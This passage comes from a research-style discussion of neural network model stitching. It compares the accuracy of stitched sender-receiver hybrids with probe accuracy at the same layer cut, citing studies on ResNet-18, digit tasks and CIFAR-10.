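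That paper also compares each mixed hybrid with a control, a self-stitch of the same sender at the same depth. Both hybrids start from the same activations, so a probe on those activations gives them the same score. If one hybrid is more accurate, the difference must come from the receivers or from how well the stitch layers trained, not from the information the sender provides.

No published study appears to compare stitched accuracy with probe accuracy at the same cut for strong senders and weak receivers. Bansal and colleagues discussed probes only as an alternative to stitching. Balogh and Jelasity trained 3,590 probes to test how well similarity scores track differences in probe accuracy, but they left task-loss stitching out of that test.

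The closest results come from Smith et al., who trained probes on untrained senders. On plain coloured squares, both the probes and the hybrids with a digit-trained receiver reached 100% at every cut of an untrained ResNet-18, so the receiver had nothing to add. On greyscale digits, the probes scored about 98% at the first three cuts and 83% at the last. A high probe score may therefore reflect an easy task rather than what the sender has learned. Smith et al. describe the stitch layer and receiver together as "a complex but fixed probe".

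CIFAR-10 is harder than these digit tasks, and Bansal and colleagues' two-class sender gives some reason to think that receivers use features. Layers from the sender's first half worked well when stitched to a ten-class receiver, so the stitch layer must have passed on more than the sender's two-class answer. But the stitch layer could still have decoded the ten classes from the sender's features itself, and without a probe at the same cuts, we can't tell how much the receiver contributed.
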